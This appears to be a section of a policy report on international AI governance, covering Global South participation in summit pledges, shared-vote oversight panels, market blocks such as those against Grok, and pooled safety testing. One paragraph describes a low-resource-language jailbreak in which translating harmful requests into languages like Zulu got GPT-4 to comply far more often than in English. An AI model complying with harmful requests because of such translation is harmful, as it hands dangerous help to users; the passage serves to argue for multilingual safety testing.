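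Treaty negotiations can be slow, but some finish quickly. The talks on transnational corporations have lasted twelve years, while 52 governments took little more than a month in 1944 to negotiate the convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Checking whether states obeyed ICAO's standards took much longer to arrange. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing foreign regulators in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, and ICAO's compulsory audits started only in 1999. The EU, which can already remove a model from its market, could begin assessing foreign AI regulators as the FAA did, without waiting for a world organisation.

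## Co-governance with non-Western states

In co-governance, several parties, here including non-Western states, share decisions about rules and oversight. If the EU began assessing foreign AI regulators, it would apply standards that Europeans had written. People in Kenya and Brazil might get safer models, but their governments would have had no say in the standards or the verdicts.

### Being consulted and having a vote

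Summit hosts like to count the countries that attended, but attendance says little about influence. It is more useful to look at five powers over a pledge:

| Power | Consultation | Shared decision |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | The host invites suggestions | A subject goes on the agenda if enough governments ask for it |
| Drafting the terms | Governments comment on a draft | The text needs their agreement |
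| Choosing auditors | The company tells them whom it has hired | They help select the auditor, or can reject one |
| Seeing the evidence | They read the public version | They get the same confidential report as the company's home government |
| Voting on a breach | They can complain | Their votes count towards the ruling |

A company or host government that only consults other states can listen to every objection and carry on unchanged, whereas objections can change the result when those states share in the decision. The Biden administration consulted twenty governments about the White House commitments in 2023, but it was free to disregard any objections they raised.

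A government may have some of these powers without the others. If Kenya helped to draft a pledge but saw none of the evidence on the company's compliance, it would know only what was public about a breach. If it saw all the evidence but the pledge's terms were vague, it would struggle to show that the company had broken them.

### Who takes part now

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) uses "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced economic and social marginalisation. Other writers call roughly the same group the Global South. These countries play a small part in most bodies and pledges that deal with frontier AI.

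The government institutes that test AI models cooperate through an international network. Ten countries and the EU signed the statement of intent behind it in Seoul in May 2024, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had joined by the network's first meeting that November, but no other African country and no Latin American country was a member.

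The companies that have signed the main pledges come from even fewer places:

| Pledge | Signatories | Where they are based | Who announced or drafted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 | United States 14, Canada 1, United Kingdom 1 | US government |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 | United States 11, China 3, South Korea 2, United Arab Emirates 2, Canada 1, France 1 | British and South Korean governments |
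| New Delhi commitments, 2026 | 13 (11 identified) | United States 6, India 4, Canada 1 | Indian government |
| White House Accord, 2026 | 6 | United States 6 | Meta's chief executive, with help from Nvidia's and from US officials |

No company identified as a signatory is from Africa or Latin America. This is partly because hardly any companies there build frontier models, so their absence alone doesn't prove that anyone was excluded. But people in both regions use the models, and their governments had little role in writing the pledges.

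The newest pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles, follows the same pattern. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others agreed to the principles in December 2026, after King Charles III had invited interested parties to a meeting in Scotland. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that focuses on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted them.

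Countries that help negotiate an agreement may not sign it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, yet Okolo and Raji found that no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025. In New Delhi, by contrast, dozens of governments endorsed a declaration that most of them probably had little part in writing.

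### The New Delhi commitments

India hosted the fourth global AI summit, the first in the Global South, from 16 to 20 February 2026. On 19 February, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Thirteen developers signed them, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the research centre Carnegie India.

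The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's briefing, names eleven of the companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket from India. None is Chinese. The summit overlapped with Chinese New Year, and one participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* described Chinese participation as "almost nonexistent".

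The companies made two promises. Under the first, "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage", each company will publish statistics, based on anonymised and aggregated data, about how people use its systems. Companies may publish them directly or through international collaborations, according to Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*. The statistics are meant to help governments understand how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. The Asia Group gives the next summit as the deadline.

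Unlike many safety pledges, this promise has a deadline and a visible result. But the announced terms set no minimum level of detail, so a company could probably keep it by publishing a page of worldwide averages. Kenya's labour ministry would need national figures, preferably by occupation. The promise was also easy for some signatories to make, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both published studies in 2025 of how people use their models.

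Under the second promise, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", companies and governments will develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise for evaluating AI in under-represented languages and cultures, with "flexibility" over tools and methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first commitment of its kind and attributes it to years of research and advocacy.

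Language testing matters for safety as well as convenience. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. GPT-4 complied with 79% of the requests in at least one of these languages, compared with less than 1% in English. Testing safeguards in these languages could reveal such weaknesses, but a company could also keep a promise to test in them by checking only how well its model answers harmless questions.

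Unlike the Seoul commitments, the New Delhi ones include no risk thresholds and no promise to withhold a dangerous model. A developer could therefore keep both New Delhi promises while releasing a model that crossed every threshold in its own safety framework. The seven American and Canadian signatories had also made the Seoul commitments, which still stand, but the four Indian signatories had not.

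Reactions were mixed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told Nolan it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all", and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that none of these risks appeared in the official outcome.

Companies are expected to report their progress through existing schemes such as the OECD's Hiroshima questionnaire. This was an odd choice for a summit about the Global South, whose companies have barely used the questionnaire. By late November, none of the four Indian developers had filed a report. They still have time, because the next summit is due in Geneva in the first half of 2027.

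India set the agenda and put jobs and languages ahead of catastrophic risks. But nothing in the announced terms lets India or any other government inspect the data behind the statistics, choose an auditor or rule on a breach.

### What the summit declaration adds

Governments issued their own statement, the New Delhi Declaration. The number of countries endorsing it grew from about 88 to 92 by March, according to the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. China, Russia and every G7 member endorsed it, including the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the statement at the previous summit in Paris.

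The declaration has seven themes, including science, skills, energy efficiency and wider access to AI. Its signatories welcomed several voluntary projects. The most relevant to enforcement is the Trusted AI Commons, a planned collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. A small regulator could use it to find out which tests exist and then ask a developer for the results. That would save the regulator work, but the developer wouldn't have to answer.

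The declaration puts no duty on companies. It also has no mechanism for tracking whether anyone keeps the voluntary commitments, as *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) notes. The American delegation rejected global governance of AI at the same summit, so it probably endorsed the declaration more because the text required so little than because Washington had changed its mind.

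### A panel with shared votes

Okolo and Raji want Global Majority countries to help draft agreements from the start instead of signing them after others have written them. They propose rotating leadership, regional working groups with real decision-making power, and independent oversight bodies with equitable representation. They also want regular reviews of how inclusive these bodies are, and a way for countries to object when the bodies are not working.

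They don't specify what share of seats would be equitable or what the bodies could decide. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is one possible model. When a state appears to have broken its obligations, a committee of ten states examines the case and makes recommendations to all the parties. The parties elect the committee so that each region of the world has a fair share of the seats.

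AI companies could accept a similar panel for the Seoul commitments, with five members from countries with frontier developers and five from other countries. Kenya, for example, could ask the panel to examine a release that seemed to break a company's safety framework. The panel would choose an auditor, read the auditor's confidential report and vote.

The voting rule would matter as much as the allocation of seats. If six of the ten votes were enough to find a breach, the five countries without developers would need only one vote from the developers' five home countries. If the rule also required a majority in each group of five, they would need three, and any three home countries could block a ruling. The home countries would be much more likely to accept the second rule. It would still improve on the present arrangement, in which the company judges itself, because three governments blocking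 a ruling would have to defend their votes to the other seven.

### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The two coalitions of civil society groups whose statement Lean reported want AI cooperation to follow the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". The phrase comes from environmental law, where it means that all countries share a problem but those that caused more of it, or can afford more, should do more. The coalitions apply it mostly to money and technology. They argue that an unequal world economy has held back digital infrastructure and skills in developing countries, and that global commitments should support locally led AI systems there.

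Countries could divide safety duties by the same principle. A country with frontier developers would have to inspect them and share incident reports, while a country that only uses their models would have much lighter obligations.

China is a difficult case because it negotiates at the UN alongside developing countries but is home to several of the leading AI companies. If duties depended on whether a country was officially classed as developed or developing, Zhipu, a Chinese company, might escape rules that applied to Mistral, a French one. Climate negotiators met this problem under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emissions targets only for industrialised countries. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining any such agreement, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

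The Montreal Protocol avoided most of this trouble. Developing countries got an extra ten years to meet the early targets, but only if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year. Richer countries paid into a fund to help developing countries switch away from the chemicals, and a committee with seven members from each group controls the money. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group. Every UN member eventually joined the protocol.

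An AI agreement could similarly base duties on the size of a model rather than the wealth of a country. A Kenyan start-up with a small model would have few duties, and Zhipu would have the same duties as OpenAI for a model of the same size. The comparison is limited because chemical companies soon had substitutes to sell, while frontier models have no obvious substitute.

### Reforming the summits

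Other proposals concern the summits where companies make their pledges. Hickok and colleagues, who work at the Delhi research centre CCG and the Global Network Initiative, point out that the summit series has no secretariat, no open procedure for choosing hosts and no agenda that lasts beyond a single meeting. Each host starts again, so nobody is responsible for following up on pledges made at the previous summit.

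Hickok and colleagues think the New Delhi summit made more room for civil society than earlier summits did, but on the host's terms. Campaigners and academics held sessions on the official programme, yet organisers excluded civil society on the day when the prime minister spoke and heads of state and senior executives attended. They call this a "participation paradox", in which outsiders get more invitations to speak but still don't help set the agenda or make decisions. They want governments, companies and civil society to deliberate in the same sessions, with a published procedure for using what each contributes.

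The South Centre's policy brief recommends that the Geneva summit review the earlier summits and their results. It also recommends that organisers pay for developing countries to take part, and that the UN hold its AI Dialogue in the Global South from the third meeting onwards. The first two meetings are in Geneva and New York, where visas and travel costs keep many people away.

These reforms are modest, and companies could still ignore criticism, but a stocktake could begin without a treaty or anyone's permission. The Swiss hosts could publicly list all twenty Seoul signatories and ask the eight without a proper safety framework when they plan to publish one. A permanent secretariat could repeat this every year, even if the next host prefers to focus on investment.

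### Would more seats make pledges stronger?

One objection is that a governance seat is of little use without technical staff. A developer could send a ministry 3,000 pages of test results, knowing that only two people there could read them. Many countries are far from able to check such evidence. Okolo and Raji count only about 13 African countries with an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025.

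The objection is strongest when a panel has to decide whether a model is dangerous, and much weaker when it only has to decide whether a company published a report on time or let an auditor in. Members can also hire help, as judges do. Since 2001 an advisory centre in Geneva has given developing countries cheap legal assistance in World Trade Organization disputes, so a government doesn't need its own team of trade lawyers to bring a case. Okolo and Raji recommend training officials and funding local research centres, and they point to the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa and AI Safety Asia, which trains civil servants. Governments would also have more reason to pay for experts if those experts had decisions to make. Singh and colleagues suggest discussing a shared scientific institution to audit models for countries that can't afford to do so themselves.

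A second worry is that more members will mean weaker terms, because the text has to satisfy the most reluctant of them. The summits seem to support this. Singh and colleagues counted how often each declaration mentioned AI safety:

| Summit | Countries endorsing, besides the EU | References to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 | 15 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 | 14 |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | 6 |
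| New Delhi, 2026 | 92 | 0 |

Counting words is a crude test, and the New Delhi text does cover "secure and trusted" AI. The Bletchley Park declaration had almost three times as many countries as the Seoul leaders' declaration and mentioned safety slightly more often. The pattern also has other explanations. The American government changed in January 2025, and France, a Western host, had already moved the discussion towards opportunity before India took over as host. A small membership doesn't guarantee strict terms either. Six American companies and one government agreed to the White House Accord, which has no stated penalty.

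The number of members probably matters less than whether each has a veto. Under consensus, one reluctant government can remove a clause, whether the group has two members or 92. A group could avoid this by letting willing countries adopt stricter terms and others join later. In New Delhi, a separate charter on access to AI resources took roughly this approach, with the support of 25 countries and international organisations. The same method could work for a right to see safety evidence.

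Governments may not speak for the people AI affects. A minister who hopes for a data centre may not want to criticise the company that would build it, and some governments might use a vote on "safety" to demand censorship. The South Centre's brief notes that data labellers and gig workers deal with AI constantly but have no influence over how it changes their work. Safety can also mean different things to the people affected. Research ICT Africa wants more attention to hate campaigns, discrimination and damage to elections, which it considers more immediate in its region than frontier risks.

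The present arrangement is no better on this point, since the American government doesn't represent data labellers in Nairobi. A panel could guard against censorship by ruling only on what a company had promised in writing, with no power to order the removal of content. It could also give some votes to people outside government, as the International Labour Organization has done since 1919. Each country sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference, two from the government, one from employers and one from workers, and they vote separately. Governments must choose the non-government delegates in agreement with the main employers' and workers' organisations, and a committee hears complaints when they don't. On an AI panel with the same rule, a union of data labellers could vote to find a breach even if its government voted against.

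## South-South cooperation as a source of enforcement power

A panel with shared votes can exist only if companies or their home governments agree to it, but any government can close its own market, cancel a contract or refuse a building permit without their agreement, even if its country has no frontier developer. Through South-South cooperation, meaning joint action without a Western state in the lead, developing countries could make a larger threat than most of them could alone.

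### What a country without a frontier developer can withhold

The most direct sanction is to cut a company off from its customers. A regulator can order internet providers to block a chatbot within hours, without having to collect a fine abroad. The harm to the company depends on how many users it loses, so Indonesia, with about 280 million people, can threaten a much larger loss than Togo can. Users lose the service, which makes a long block unpopular, and some will get around it with software that hides their location. A block also doesn't stop people from using open-weight models, which they can download and run without the developer's help.

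Data is a less obvious source of pressure. Public institutions hold some of the texts and recordings that developers need in languages such as Quechua and Hausa. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) reports that more than thirty institutions contribute data to LatAm-GPT, a Latin American language model, under licences that usually let them keep ownership and limit how others may use the material. Institutions could write similar licences that end if a developer breaks a specified safety pledge. But a developer can't easily remove data from a model it has already trained, so in practice an institution could withhold only new data.

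Governments also control electricity and land. In May 2026 Kenya halted a $1 billion data centre project that would have used about a third of the country's generating capacity, according to *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, a commentary from the South African Institute of International Affairs. Kenya was protecting its power supply rather than enforcing a pledge, but a government could attach safety conditions to a permit. Companies have plenty of other places to build, though, since Africa hosts only about 1% of the world's data centre capacity. A government has more leverage once a data centre is built, because the company can't move the building.

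Public contracts are the remaining source of pressure, and they work best when several buyers act together.

### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

Indonesia announced on 10 January 2026 that it would temporarily restrict access to xAI's chatbot, Grok (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*). People had used it to make sexually explicit images of women and children without their consent. Malaysia suspended the service the next day. Ng and Tarigan (2026), in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, describe the two as the first countries to block it. The Philippines soon followed.

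The blocks were short. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access before the end of January, after X, the social network that carries Grok, agreed to safety measures, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X promised in writing to comply with Indonesian law (Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced conditional restoration of access*). xAI also told the Philippines that it would adapt Grok to the local market, including the "total exclusion of pornographic content".

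X's promise to Indonesia is a rare example of a pledge by an AI company that is backed by a sanction. Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* quotes a senior official, Alexander Sabar, who said the ministry would keep supervising Grok and could suspend it again if it found violations. The promise is binding because the ministry, rather than the company, can impose a consequence. Sabar summarised the promise as "concrete steps for service improvement and prevention of misuse", which is too general for an outsider to check, though the written text may be more specific.

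The blocks probably don't deserve all the credit. Regulators in Europe had also condemned the images or opened inquiries, and in mid-January X had announced limits on Grok's ability to edit photographs of real people. It also helped that officials could find the offending images by looking at X. They would have had no easy way to discover that a company had skipped a promised test for biological weapons risks.

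### Nigeria and Brazil act against Meta

In July 2024, Nigeria's competition and consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million, about half a day of its worldwide revenue, and ordered it to change how WhatsApp shared users' data. The investigation had taken more than three years. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. Meta also faced a $32.8 million fine from Nigeria's data protection regulator, and it told a court that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in the country.

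Meta stayed in Nigeria, and in October 2025 the company and the data protection regulator told the court that they had reached a settlement. Meta would have lost tens of millions of users by leaving, so Nigeria could risk ignoring Meta's threat, but a country of two million people might have given in. It is less clear how much WhatsApp changed its data sharing.

Brazil acted much faster. On 26 June 2024, Meta's new privacy policy took effect, allowing it to train generative AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Six days later, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop or be fined R$50,000 (about $9,000) a day. Meta switched off some of its generative AI features in Brazil. The authority lifted the ban on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, give them a simpler way to object and exclude data from under-18s' accounts.

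The daily fine was trivial for Meta, but the order worked because the company couldn't lawfully use the data until it accepted the authority's conditions. A check before release would similarly stop a developer from earning money on a model. Meta still got most of what it wanted, since it could train on users' data unless they objected and didn't have to ask for their consent.

All these governments acted without a special law on AI, using rules about online content, consumer protection and personal data. Such rules seldom require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities or follow its own safety framework, so a regulator would usually need more than these rules to enforce promises to do so.

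### Few binding rules and fewer audits

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed how 135 countries governed AI up to 30 September 2025. It counted each subject that a country's framework covered, such as safety, children's rights, labour or redress, as one case. In the Global South, 78% of these cases were non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. The average number of subjects covered in a Global South country has risen from 2.5 to 4.7 since the first edition, but mostly through strategies and guidelines that nobody can enforce.

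Adams and colleagues recorded 76 gains in enforceability between the two editions, only nine of them in the Global South. The EU's AI Act, which was counted separately in each of 21 member states, accounts for 51. Without those, the Global North would have made 16 gains, which is still a wide gap because 98 of the 135 countries are in the Global South.

One exception is Peru, which adopted a binding decree in 2025 that covers 13 of the index's subjects, bans some manipulative uses of AI and requires human rights assessments before high-risk uses. But binding rules may have little effect if nobody implements them, and Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in only 45% of the Global South cases with an active framework.

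In a foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar, the head of an American foundation, attributes the weakness to a lack of bargaining power, because governments have to regulate technologies they depend on and can't yet replace. The actions against Meta fit this explanation quite well, since Nigeria and Brazil are two of the largest markets in the Global South.

Regulators also lack evidence. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) searched for published outside audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty from the past decade, and no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. The United Kingdom, by contrast, had 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024.

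One of their unpublished audits examined a model that a Latin American government was using to decide which children might need protection, based on records of 3.9 million children. Its developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranked children by risk. But at the threshold that triggered an alert, it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities separated from their families. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never released it.

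Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that a lack of funding limits auditing more than a lack of skill does, because people will learn to audit if somebody requires audits and pays for them. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion up to 2028 but sets aside less than 0.5 per cent of it for oversight. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out audits, so it would gain from the spending they recommend. But it also completed thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, working with local teams on limited resources, and found risks worth fixing in every system.

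Most of these audits cover welfare, health and farming systems rather than frontier developers' pledges. Frontier models are harder to test, and ministries already struggle with simpler checks. In April 2026 South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy because at least six of its 67 academic references were fabricated. SAIIA reports that the department had used generative AI to draft the document without checking the output.

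### What pooling adds

Suppose eight countries each bring a developer $10 million a year in profit from public contracts. The developer has promised to test its safeguards in their main languages before every release, and it could save $24 million by skipping the tests. A country checking alone might have a 20% chance of detecting and proving the breach, while a joint testing team might have a 40% chance. If the countries cancel their contracts for a year after proving a breach, the developer's expected loss is:

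| | 20% chance of detection and proof | 40% chance of detection and proof |
|---|---|---|
| One country cancels | $2m | $4m |
| All eight cancel | $16m | $32m |

Only the last figure exceeds the $24 million the developer would save. In this example the countries have to share both the testing and the sanction, because neither is enough alone.

Testing in local languages is a natural place to start. Swahili speakers live in several East African countries, so one team could test models with a set of harmful requests in Swahili and share the results with every government in the region. Sharma and Munga propose temporary working groups on specific problems, including one that would connect LatAm-GPT with Bhashini, India's language technology programme, and with developers of African language models. South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing, which already serves researchers across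 southern Africa, could run tests on open-weight models. For closed models such as GPT or Claude, testers would still need access from the developer.

Governments could then recognise one another's results. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, recommends that a pilot in one country count as evidence in its neighbours, beginning with health, education, agriculture and climate adaptation, digital identity, and cross-border payments. Developers would have a reason to cooperate, since one test could replace eight. However, they might take every model to the most lenient tester. The other governments could guard against this by repeating a random sample of tests, as the engineers did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

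Cai and Guan also want countries in a region to agree to buy cloud services, computing power and access to models together. Latin American governments have bought vaccines jointly since the late 1970s, through a fund run by the Pan American Health Organization. Vaccines are easier to buy jointly because most countries need the same product, whereas a tax office and a hospital may want different AI systems. A regional group could begin with a few services that many agencies need, such as translation.

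A threat to cancel is credible only if the buyer can manage without the supplier. Cai and Guan therefore recommend "non-lock-in" clauses, which would let a government take its data with it, connect other companies' software and have local engineers trained to run the system. They also want the buying country's regulators to be able to audit model weights and the sources of training data. Frontier developers would probably refuse to give a small ministry their weights, but they might grant it the right to see the results of named tests. A standard contract would at least spare each country from negotiating these terms alone.

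A regional regulator would go further, and the idea has some support from business. Louisa Tomar of the Center for International Private Enterprise argues in Diplomatic Courier that regional rules can reduce uncertainty and compliance costs. So far, regional bodies have mostly written guidance. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of July 2024 covers all 55 member states and calls for data and models suited to African languages, but it places no enforceable duty on companies.

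Africa has experience with stronger regional institutions. The competition commission of COMESA, a trade bloc of 21 African countries, has reviewed company mergers since 2013 and can impose fines. Governments could have a similar body receive incident reports and rule on broken safety promises. They would have to give up some control to it, which may be why they have found it easier to agree on strategies.

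Earlier South-South programmes also suggest starting small. Sharma and Munga describe how some farming techniques that Brazil shared from its savannah contributed to soil degradation and water stress in African countries until local farmers and researchers adapted them. India's programme to connect African universities and hospitals with Indian ones suffered from delays and unclear responsibilities. An AI testing scheme could fail in the same ways if it used Indian test questions in Kenya, or if no agency had a budget and a duty to run it.

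### The World AI Cooperation Organization and BRICS

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed. The signatories include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and most members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to the international lawyer Magliveras (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) that representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam attended a further signing on 31 July.

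According to Magliveras, the organisation is designed to deal only with civilian AI, and any state may apply to join. Its functions include helping members build expertise, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and aligning rules and technical standards. A Council of member states makes the decisions, and a Secretariat supports it. The Council seeks consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided at least two-thirds of all members attend. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend and as few as 14 could carry a decision.

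The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so the organisation could begin work with very few members. Magliveras thinks it might eventually produce legally binding principles on AI. Even then, member governments would have to enforce them, because the functions he lists don't include inspecting companies, hearing complaints against them or imposing penalties. Companies may also give the organisation money if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. A developer could therefore help fund the body that writes the standards for its products.

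BRICS is a looser group, named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, that has since admitted several other countries. At their July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, BRICS leaders welcomed Indonesia as a member, and Nigeria, Malaysia and eight others as partner countries, and adopted a statement on the global governance of AI (BRICS, 2025). In May 2026, foreign ministers promised to implement that statement, NDTV reported. The declaration from the September 2026 summit in New Delhi recognises AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and development, according to *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026).

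BRICS wants the United Nations, rather than bodies led by the OECD, to be the centre of AI governance. SAIIA doubts that BRICS members could agree on common rules, because they regulate AI differently, and considers collective bargaining more realistic. The group has one tool that could reach companies directly, the New Development Bank, which its members founded to finance infrastructure. SAIIA wants the bank to pay for shared computing power. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's main recommendation is that funders make independent evaluation a condition of funding. The bank could also adopt this condition and stop payments to any borrower that refused to be evaluated.

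| Body | Members | Main powers | Can it bind a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 29 founding signatories, with others since | Align standards, build expertise, take decisions by vote | Only through member governments |
| BRICS | Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and later members | Joint statements; loans through its bank | Only a borrower, through the terms of a loan |
| African Union | 55 African states | A shared strategy; coordination of national policies | Only through member governments |

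### Independence from the West and dependence on China

Supporters present WAICO as a way for poorer countries to escape rules written elsewhere. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi Jinping describes it as an answer to the call of the Global South, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, says that every nation "needs a seat at the table". Xinhua is China's state news agency, so its favourable coverage is to be expected. There is also a practical argument that a government able to buy from either American or Chinese companies is better placed to insist on safety terms than one with a single possible supplier.

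Chinese open-weight models have already given some countries that choice. SAIIA points out that Malaysia built its national AI programme on a DeepSeek model, and that nobody in Washington can switch off downloaded weights. However, Chinese companies have begun to withhold their best systems, and a downloaded model still needs chips that usually come from abroad. Open weights also make enforcement harder, because the developer isn't running a service that a regulator could suspend.

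Dependence on China could weaken enforcement much as dependence on the United States could. A government that relies on Chinese models, loans and data centres may not want to punish a Chinese developer. Although WAICO's voting rule gives no single member a veto, the organisation has its headquarters in Shanghai, and China will probably supply much of its money and expertise. WAICO could show its independence by asking the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments when they will publish their missing safety frameworks. Cai and Guan recommend the same non-lock-in clauses for Chinese suppliers as for American and European ones.

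Cai and Guan don't expect the Global South to form a third bloc soon. India and Fiji have very different capabilities, some countries rely on American cloud services while others use Chinese infrastructure, and their governments want different things from AI. They expect looser cooperation on particular issues, and they admit that most of it has not yet gone beyond declarations and working groups.

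These differences let companies play one country off against another. If Kenya made outside testing a condition for building a data centre, a developer could offer the investment to a neighbour that set no such condition. The neighbour would be tempted to accept, even if both governments would prefer the tests. Developers face the same commitment problem among themselves.

A short list of common minimum terms would reduce the temptation, especially if the countries also agreed not to offer tax breaks to a company that another member had suspended. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines could have tried something like this in January 2026, when all three blocked Grok within days of one another. Instead, each obtained its own promises from the company. If they had negotiated a single agreement, a breach proved in the Philippines could have brought back the blocks in all three countries.
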